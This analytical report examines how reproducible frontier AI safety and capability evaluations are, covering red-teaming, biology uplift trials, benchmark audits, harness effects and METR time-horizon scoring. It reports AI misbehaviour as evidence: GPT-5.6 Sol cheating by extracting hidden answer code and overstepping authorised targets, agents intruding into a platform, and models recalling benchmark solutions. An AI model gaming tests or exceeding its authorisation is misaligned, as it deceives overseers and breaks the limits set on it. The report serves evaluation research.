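Outsiders may also test a different model from the one the developer tested. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scores far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Claude Fable 5 has filters that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tests. An outsider who ran the same tasks through Fable 5 would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8, and could wrongly conclude that Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 was too high.

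### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time with a model and judge how much it could help someone cause harm. UK AISI uses two versions. In scenario-based probing, the expert works through fairly well-defined steps, such as those of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, the expert starts from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and explores how far the model can get.

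The online guide's page *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2 out of 4, labelled "force multiplier" on the scale, and that none gave it the highest rating. A second team could reuse the scale and the scenarios but not the conversations, because an expert chooses each question in light of the last answer, and a better follow-up question might have produced a more dangerous reply. UK AISI says evaluators usually test each scenario only once, so they often have no measure of how much the result depends on the expert.

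Expert red-teaming seems to fit best in Leonelli's class of non-standard experiments, where readers rely on the investigators' skill. Two experts carried out the chemical red-teaming of Mythos Preview, and with so few, a reader mostly has to trust that other competent experts would have reached a similar view. The strongest argument against this classification is that red-teaming could use more experts, just as psychologists deal with differences between people by recruiting more of them. With 30 experts per scenario, red-teaming would become a semi-standardised experiment, but specialists with relevant knowledge are scarce.

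The rating step of red-teaming is easy to check, because a second expert can rate the recorded conversations without seeing the first expert's ratings. This check falls under what Leonelli calls reproducible observation. If the two experts agree, the rating probably doesn't depend on one person's temperament, but the first expert may still have failed to ask the right question in the conversation they both rated.

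Current decisions rely heavily on this design. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic relied mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts to determine that the model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to build a novel chemical or biological weapon. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic called the corresponding judgement "much less clear" than for previous models. When the evidence is that close to the threshold, using a different set of experts could plausibly reverse the conclusion.

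### Uplift trials

Uplift trials add a comparison group, which red-teaming lacks. The guide's page *CB Threat Models* says that Anthropic's participants were biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise. In the Mythos Preview trial on virology protocols, participants without AI scored an average of 0.27, and the highest average was 0.68, with an agentic version of the model. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

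Those figures contain two comparisons, one between people with and without AI and one between two models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises organisations for using the word "uplift" inconsistently, and notes that OpenAI has applied it to changes between model versions. A second team has to know which comparison supports the claim, because a model can be much better than an old model but only slightly better than a search engine.

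Human uplift trials have no common design either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported such a trial. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies with samples of eight, ten, 57 and 100 people, among others. Some measured work in a physical laboratory and others measured answers on a screen.

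### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the companies supplied without their safety classifiers.

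The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rates for individual tasks.

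| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

Four people with AI and five without completed the core sequence, so the trial found no significant benefit (P = 0.759). No individual task showed a significant difference in the full sample. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner.

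Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues ran a further analysis that pooled the five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and some reduction in success, but makes a threefold increase unlikely. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group got further at 21 of them. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but this rests on an analysis they chose after the main result proved uninformative.

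The protocol fixed much of how the trial was run. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using an auditable procedure. Couriers mixed samples from both groups before handing them over, so the scientists who scored them didn't know which group a sample came from. Active Site registered its design before the trial and its analysis plan before anyone saw results by group. It has also published its analysis code. In these respects the trial resembles a clinical trial, which Leonelli counts as a standardised experiment.

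Even so, the researchers made three changes to the registered protocol. On the second day, they added an easier pipetting standard because few people were passing. After the trial, but before they learned who was in which group, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, to match what their own staff could achieve. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers. All three changes look reasonable, but a team repeating the trial would have to decide whether to copy the registered protocol or the final one.

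The trial could not hold the treatment constant, whereas a team repeating a drug trial can normally obtain the same drug. The AI group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. People's use of the models also varied, from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) per person, and 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. The trial is therefore better classed as semi-standardised, alongside experimental psychology.

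The models were also out of date by the time the results were published. METR counted four new frontier models during the trial. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and they cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month. The trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about later ones, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

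An exact repeat with another 153 people could also easily miss a substantial effect of AI, so a second finding of no difference would be weak evidence that there is none. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rate they actually saw, a trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard approximation suggests that raising that chance to 80% would take more than 300 people in each group. Setting easier tasks or giving credit for partial progress would probably be cheaper than recruiting that many people.

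Results look different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That figure seems to be a ratio of odds, since accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The novices used several of the same models as Active Site's participants, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The results may differ because handling cells and equipment takes skills that text does not teach. Consistent with this, participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The studies' different tasks and scoring methods could also explain the gap. A better test would give the same novices both the written questions and the bench work.

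*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a smaller pilot, argues that "uplift" is poorly defined without a specific account of the attacker, and that studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing whether uplift occurred. In the pilot, for instance, the AI invented details about the laboratory's equipment and confused the volunteers. Hong and colleagues' study partly supports this view, because its step-by-step records were more informative than its pass rates. But a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs an estimate of the effect's size, which a description can't supply.

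Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, not money, and that later trials could be quicker. It also says adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place. It proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks that developers run on every model are still predictive. This schedule makes sense for models that a developer can withdraw or restrict later but, as METR acknowledges, it doesn't work for irreversible releases.

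### Investigations of a single behaviour or incident

Some evaluations begin with one worrying behaviour. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has separate sections on whether the model can reason opaquely, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. Other evaluations begin with an incident, such as OpenAI's agents' intrusion into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026.

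Investigating an incident and trying to reproduce it belong to different classes. An incident happens once, under conditions nobody chose, and investigators work from whatever logs survive. Their work is closest to a medical case report, where the relevant test is whether another skilled observer would find similar patterns in the same records. Trying to provoke the behaviour again in a sandbox is an experiment, but a failure to provoke it may only mean that the investigators missed one of the original conditions.

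Researchers can easily run experiments on a behaviour they can trigger at will, but they have many choices to make in designing them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether models show anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The study ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the prompt, the wording of the question and other details. Depending on the version, the results showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Anchoring isn't dangerous, but a test of whether a model keeps secrets involves most of the same choices.

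Vaccaro also points out that each extra version takes seconds to run and costs pennies. Repeating a published version is therefore easy, but a successful repeat shows very little, because the first team may have tried hundreds of versions before choosing that one. A second team would learn more by varying the prompt and the setting to see how often the behaviour persists. This is scoping reproducibility, so such experiments fit best in the semi-standardised class.

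### Evaluations that span several classes

A single evaluation can belong to several classes. In a capture-the-flag test, for example, rescoring the saved transcripts is computational, unless the grader is an AI model whose marks vary between runs. Rerunning the tasks with the same harness is a standardised experiment. Elicitation depends on expertise, and one good engineer may find an approach that another misses.

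A system card's conclusion is even harder to classify. Anthropic had to weigh expert ratings, trial results and benchmark scores together to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold. A second team could reproduce every number and still weigh them differently. The only way to check that judgement is to give the same evidence to other competent people, ideally before they know what the developer decided.

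Access to the model is a separate difficulty. Leonelli groups non-standard experiments with research on rare, perishable or inaccessible materials, and a closed checkpoint resembles these. Outsiders can examine it only if the owner lets them, and not at all once the owner deletes it. Anyone who wants to repeat Active Site's trial with the original models would need three companies to supply year-old versions without safety classifiers.

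A checkpoint is a file, so unlike an archaeological find, it can be copied. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) draws on a distinction between the natural sciences, where researchers can't copy the original materials, and computational work, where they can share code and data. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise counts the ease of copying code, data and models as an advantage of AI research. A developer could give ten laboratories the same checkpoint without using any of it up, so checkpoints are scarce only because their owners restrict access to them.

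This objection doesn't defeat the classification, because Leonelli's own examples include very costly strains of genetically modified mice, which people make and other laboratories can't use because of the expense. It matters little to an outsider why she can't get the material, since either way she has to rely on the skill and honesty of those who have it.

The objection affects what we should expect of the owner. Nobody blames an archaeologist for failing to provide a second find, but a developer that asks outsiders to trust its experts has usually chosen not to provide the access that would make such trust less necessary. It may have good reasons, such as the risk that someone steals the model, but those are reasons to limit access to a few vetted teams in a secure setting, as biobanks do with scarce samples, and not evidence that replication is impossible.

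### Tools for standardising evaluations

Several organisations are trying to make evaluations easier to repeat. UK AISI writes its tests in Inspect, an open-source framework it released. Inspect handles prompts, conversations, agent tools and grading, so two teams that use the same Inspect code and settings can avoid many accidental differences between their harnesses.

Croissant Tasks, a format developed by Benjelloun and colleagues, describes an evaluation in a form that computers can read, and an AI agent then writes new software from the description. Because the new software is independent of the original, it can expose faults that a shared harness would repeat. Benjelloun and colleagues have so far tried this on only five benchmark papers, none of which describes a dangerous-capability evaluation, and they present the results as a demonstration of feasibility.

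The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, says consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The draft's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. In a companion document, NIST proposes statistical models for expressing the uncertainty of benchmark scores and demonstrates them on 22 frontier models.

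NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will begin with models that process images and text. Keeping the data secret prevents models from memorising the answers, but nobody else can rerun the test without NIST's cooperation.

Most of this guidance applies to evaluations that were already fairly standardised. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) leaves out red-teaming, agent evaluations and the interpretation of results. It says many of its practices carry over to agents, but that agents also raise questions about reliability, harness design and sandbox configuration. It refers readers to NIST's draft and a METR protocol for those questions.

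For uplift trials, *Principles and Guidelines* offers 33 recommendations. It argues that existing standards for medical trials assume a treatment that stays the same, and it advises researchers to use one fixed model version throughout a study. It also suggests a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, stricter than the 0.05 Active Site used. A stricter level reduces false discoveries but, with the same number of participants, makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect, which may be the worse mistake when testing for dangerous capabilities. A developer that adopted the recommendation without recruiting many more people would find it easier to report that its model gave no significant uplift.

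Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data, addresses the problem of hidden choices. In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact model version, the full prompts, the computing limits, the rules for retries and refusals, and the grader's instructions. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This last item may be the most useful for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a low score is less trustworthy if the developer tried only two prompts before reporting it than if it tried 200.

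### What a fixed protocol can miss

A standardised protocol that worked well for last year's model may underestimate this year's, which might be able to use tools that the old harness doesn't offer or need more time than the old limit allows. UK AISI considers it an open question how much effort to put into tailoring elicitation to each model, because tailored results are harder to compare across models and untailored results give less information about the limits of what a model can do.

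Active Site faced the same conflict. Pinning the models, as the *Principles and Guidelines* advises, would have given every participant in the AI group the same treatment throughout. Adding GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made the results more relevant to the models people were using by the end, but harder to attribute to a particular model. Pinning is better for measuring the effect of a given model, while updating is better for estimating what a determined novice could do at the time.

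Outdated protocols are most serious for rule-out results, because they can miss an ability the model has but can hardly make it appear to have one it lacks. A developer that keeps its protocol fixed so that results stay comparable may produce a series of rule-out results that are consistent but increasingly misleading.

The best compromise is probably for the developer to run the fixed protocol on every model, so that scores remain comparable, and then give a separate team a set number of hours and a set computing budget to beat that score by any method. The developer would announce the hours and budget in advance and publish what the team tried. Every model would get the same amount of effort, though the prompts would differ. A second team could then use the same hours and budget to see whether it can get a higher score.

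## What has happened when evaluation results were checked?

Researchers who check AI evaluation results often get different numbers, sometimes very different ones. Usually they have changed something, such as the checkpoint, the harness or the scoring rule, so the original result may still be accurate for the conditions in which it was produced. Three of the eight published cases in the table concern a dangerous capability, and the rest come from ordinary capability benchmarks or academic research.

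| Result checked | Kept the same | Changed | Outcome | Dangerous capability? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizons of recent models (2026) | Runs, tasks, scores | Curve-fitting method | Up to 20% lower | Autonomy |
| Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Runs | Treatment of cheating | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Autonomy |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark (2026) | Problems and tests | Reviewers | 59.4% of 138 problems flawed | No |
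| GPT-6 Astra on puzzle games (2026) | Model and games | Harness, reasoning effort | 62.7% or 99.9% | No |
| o3 on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (2025) | Benchmark | Model version, probably problems and computing budget | 25%, then about 10% | No |
| Cyber benchmarks run by three institutes (2025) | Two open models, baseline settings | A few settings | Mostly small differences | Cyber |
| Five prompting techniques (2024) | Technique | Models, questions, some wording | Four showed no significant effect | No |
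| Software engineering studies (2025) | Code and data | Possibly the model | None of five fully repeated | No |

### Recomputing METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, usually with eight attempts at each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve assumes that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

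p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks, so METR has to extend their curves towards the edge of the data to find this point, and a shallower curve reaches it at a longer task length. Without any new runs, METR found that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

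METR then tried other defensible ways of estimating horizons, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, its highest-scoring model at the time. Using different curve shapes lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Dropping the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because this removed a few AI research tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

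In another test, METR treated Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to nine, because failures on a few very easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve.

Task lengths are uncertain too. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

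METR finds that reasonable choices generally leave a model's horizon within the published confidence interval, which often spans a factor of two in each direction. A 20% correction therefore hardly affects a claim that a model is far below a dangerous level, but it could reverse a claim about a model near the threshold. Others can check this because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data.

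### Scoring a model that cheats

A scoring decision made a much larger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three readings of the same runs:

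- If cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's standard rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.
- If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding a bug in the test as the same as doing the work. The best choice depends on the threat being evaluated, since a model that finds unexpected bugs in a test environment has shown a skill that matters for cyberattacks, even if it has shown little ability to complete long software projects.

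METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. OpenAI had shared those scores, so the conclusion is only partly an independent check. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

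OpenAI later built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Attacking an unauthorised target isn't quite the same as cheating on a test, but this result and METR's suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to overstep its limits is not confined to METR's tasks.

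### Flawed tests in a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems. A model changes the code, and a program runs hidden tests to see whether the change works. OpenAI released it in 2024 after three experts independently reviewed each candidate problem and removed faulty ones. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were limiting progress.

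OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not include, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

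That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote a correct solution to every problem, without guessing what the hidden tests required, might have scored only about 84%.

OpenAI also found a fault in SWE-bench Verified that raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it used knowledge of the software's later release notes. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three companies' models about the benchmark, all the models reproduced details of some problems or solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same.

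The audit can't be used to estimate the benchmark's overall accuracy, because OpenAI examined only problems that o3 tended to fail. Tests that reject correct answers would show up among those problems, but tests that accept wrong answers would mostly be among the other 362.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives two scores for the same model in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%.

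With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, but this explains very little of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

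Spending more did not make up for the weaker Standard harness. The run at maximum effort cost $26,098 with that harness and $17,332 with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI had already noticed the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

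Both of Astra's scores are valid, but readers need to know which harness produced each one. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

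If these games measured a dangerous capability, a claim that a model lacks it would have to be based on the higher score, as with GPT-4 Turbo and Project Naptime. The gap may be unusually large here because models score better in these games when they remember what they have learned over many moves. It would probably be smaller on a set of short, separate questions.

### The o3 gap on FrontierMath

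In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The following April, Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, published its own results, in which o3 solved about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Epoch AI had tested a different model from the one OpenAI tested. According to BusinessGhana, ARC Prize had benchmarked a pre-release version of o3 and said that the public version was "a different model", tuned for chat and product use. ARC Prize also said that every released computing tier was smaller than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said that the company had optimised the released version for speed and practical use. Epoch AI suggested that the results might also differ because OpenAI used a better harness, more computing power, or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 that Epoch AI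 used.

So many things changed at once that nobody can say how much each contributed to the gap. The gap is therefore not a failed direct replication, and it doesn't show that OpenAI misreported its score. Epoch AI would have needed the December checkpoint and OpenAI's settings to check the 25% score.

For a dangerous-capability evaluation, whether the tested model is stronger or weaker than the released one matters more than the size of the gap. If the tested model is stronger, a result ruling out a dangerous capability still holds for the released model. If the released model is stronger, because of later training or better tools, the result may be worthless.

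The test was also less independent than it first appeared. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and has the problems and solutions for all but 50. Rerunning the test on questions OpenAI already has cannot show whether that access affected the original score. A separate score on the 50 withheld questions would be better evidence.

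### Joint tests by government institutes

An international network of government AI institutes has run three joint exercises to find out where its members' methods differ. In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on three general benchmarks. According to Singapore AISI, each team recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow and how long answers could be, so that the teams could compare their effects. NIST says the exercise focused on methods rather than new safety results. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second exercise, which explored whether results change with the language of the test.

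The third exercise, whose results appeared in July 2025, included cyberattack skills. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) says that its AI Office and the UK and Australian institutes ran the cyber evaluations. They tested two open models on the same two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then varied some of the settings.

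UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that most changes had little effect. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and changing a single tool or prompt made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. UK AISI cautions that the exercise had limited statistical power and that more capable models might respond differently. For instance, a stronger model might make good use of five million tokens, which these two did not.

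The cyber strand is the closest case here to a direct replication of a dangerous-capability evaluation, because separate teams tested the same models on the same tasks with agreed settings. However, UK AISI's summary does not list the institutes' baseline scores side by side, so it does not show how closely the scores agreed. UK AISI also reports that the models ran into bugs in the practice computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the bugs may have lowered the success rates.

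Another part of the exercise examined fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two AI models and a group of people graded the agents' behaviour as "pass" or "fail". One AI grader disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. The AI graders were more lenient than the human graders for most languages, so a second team that relied on the AI graders could easily have judged the same behaviour safer than a team using human graders.

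In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent failed if it refused a harmless task, and on some tasks it also failed if it couldn't operate its tools. These are reasonable rules for judging how well an agent handles risk, but they mean a low pass rate doesn't show how often the agent did something harmful. To measure only harm, a team would have to rescore the records.

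### Replications that failed

Some published effects largely disappeared when other researchers tried to reproduce them. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) retested five claims about how prompts affect a model's reasoning. The researchers gave six models 750 questions, with and without each kind of prompt.

The best-known technique is to add "Let's think step by step" to a question. The original study reported an average improvement of about 36%, but Vaugrante and colleagues found none on average. Telling the model to act as an expert and adding emotional appeals each improved accuracy by about 1%, which was not significant. Describing the user as educated or uneducated also made no significant difference. Repeating the question helped two Llama models but none of the others.

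These were indirect replications because the researchers changed the models, the questions and some of the wording. The original effects may have been real for older models. Newer models often reason step by step without being told to, so the instruction may add nothing. However, the researchers found no benefit even with GPT-3.5, which often does not reason this way unprompted. The researchers also expected the replications to fail and chose their questions by hand, so another team might get somewhat different results.

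The case against emotional appeals is stronger because it comes partly from the original study's numbers. That study highlighted a relative improvement of 115%, but when Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the average across all its benchmarks and appeals, they got 2.58%. They say the study emphasised the appeals that worked best.

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) came closer to direct replication in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*. They examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of these used OpenAI models and supplied code and data that looked complete, but only five had materials complete enough to run. They repeated each of the five experiments several times and checked whether the published figures fell within the range of their new results. They could not fully reproduce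 any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible.

Nobody managed to test the other thirteen papers, so their results should not count as contradicted. The five failures are ambiguous too, because a company can update a commercial model after a paper comes out. OpenAI says a fixed version of a model stays stable, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how stable it is in practice. Without the original model, they could not tell whether the first team had made a mistake or the model had changed.

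### Outside checks of dangerous-capability claims

Outsiders who test for dangerous capabilities mostly run their own evaluations instead of repeating the developer's. In 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes both tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological, cyber and software abilities. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes UK AISI describing these as "separate but complementary tests". Dividing the work let the institutes test more, but it meant neither was trying to confirm the other's results.

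METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, contrasts with its later work on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged that the model added little risk of automated AI research or of a model copying itself and escaping control. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, but it is still far shorter than a research project that takes months, so the uncertainty does little to weaken METR's judgement about such projects.

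OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. FoxxeLabs' *Cross-Lab Safety Evaluations Expose Misalignment Detection Gaps*, a secondary account, says this was the first such exercise between competing companies and that it examined misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The exercise is better evidence of how the models behave than of what they can do. FoxxeLabs concludes that testing before release increasingly fails to predict real-world behaviour, but test results can't establish that without measurements of how the same models behaved after release.

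Claude Mythos Preview has had more outside scrutiny than most models. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites independent evaluations by UK AISI and by CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. But it argues that outsiders still cannot reproduce the safety claims, because Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report and relied substantially on internal methods. The paper also calls this release the most cooperative disclosure currently observable, even though it campaigns for stricter disclosure and might be expected to emphasise the gaps.

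UK AISI's repeated cyber-range runs indirectly check Anthropic's conclusions, and Hong and colleagues' trial did not check any single developer's result. None of these cases is a direct replication of a developer's dangerous-capability result by people the developer does not control, and none involves a second team repeating a biological evaluation. Such replications may have been done but not published, particularly where evaluators have signed confidentiality agreements.

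### Why the numbers disagree

Results in these cases most often disagree because of differences in model version, harness, scoring and tasks. When the gap is large, chance probably matters less than people expect. Chance could not plausibly turn 62.7% into 99.9% on the same games, so a team that responded by running more attempts would waste its money.

The two teams usually do better if they change one thing at a time, starting with whatever takes the least effort. They can first score each other's transcripts, which requires no access to the model and would have revealed the disputes over cheating and lenient graders. Next, they can swap harnesses and run a small sample of tasks. If a gap remains, they need to test the same checkpoint on the same tasks, which may require the developer's help. Even without the December checkpoint, Epoch AI could have run the released o3 model on the original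 180 problems to see how much the choice of problems mattered.

Some evaluation errors make a model look less capable than it is, including weak harnesses, broken practice computers and tests that reject correct answers. Others make it look more capable, such as leaked solutions, lenient graders and METR's curve-fitting mistake. Checks have found both kinds, so a second look doesn't always make a model seem more dangerous. But a developer that claims a model lacks a dangerous capability should look hardest for errors that hide ability.

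Published checks don't show how often evaluation results are wrong. A gap between a famous company's score and an outsider's is news, while a rerun that gives the same result may never be published. Auditors also tend to look where they already suspect errors, as OpenAI did when it selected problems that o3 kept failing. Other biases make errors seem rarer than they are. Angermeir and colleagues could only try to reproduce studies that supplied code, and studies without code may well be less reliable. A confidentiality agreement may prevent an outside evaluator from publishing a disagreement. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to check a random sample of results and publish every outcome.

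## How many runs and how many evaluators does a conclusion need?

UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack on its own. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database, including stealing passwords and moving between computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 runs.

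### Is six out of ten better than three?

Suppose a checkpoint has a fixed chance of finishing the attack each time it tries. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of that chance, and a 95% confidence interval shows how rough. It is a range of possible success rates, from a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and contains every rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors. For an observed share p in n runs, with z = 1.96, it is

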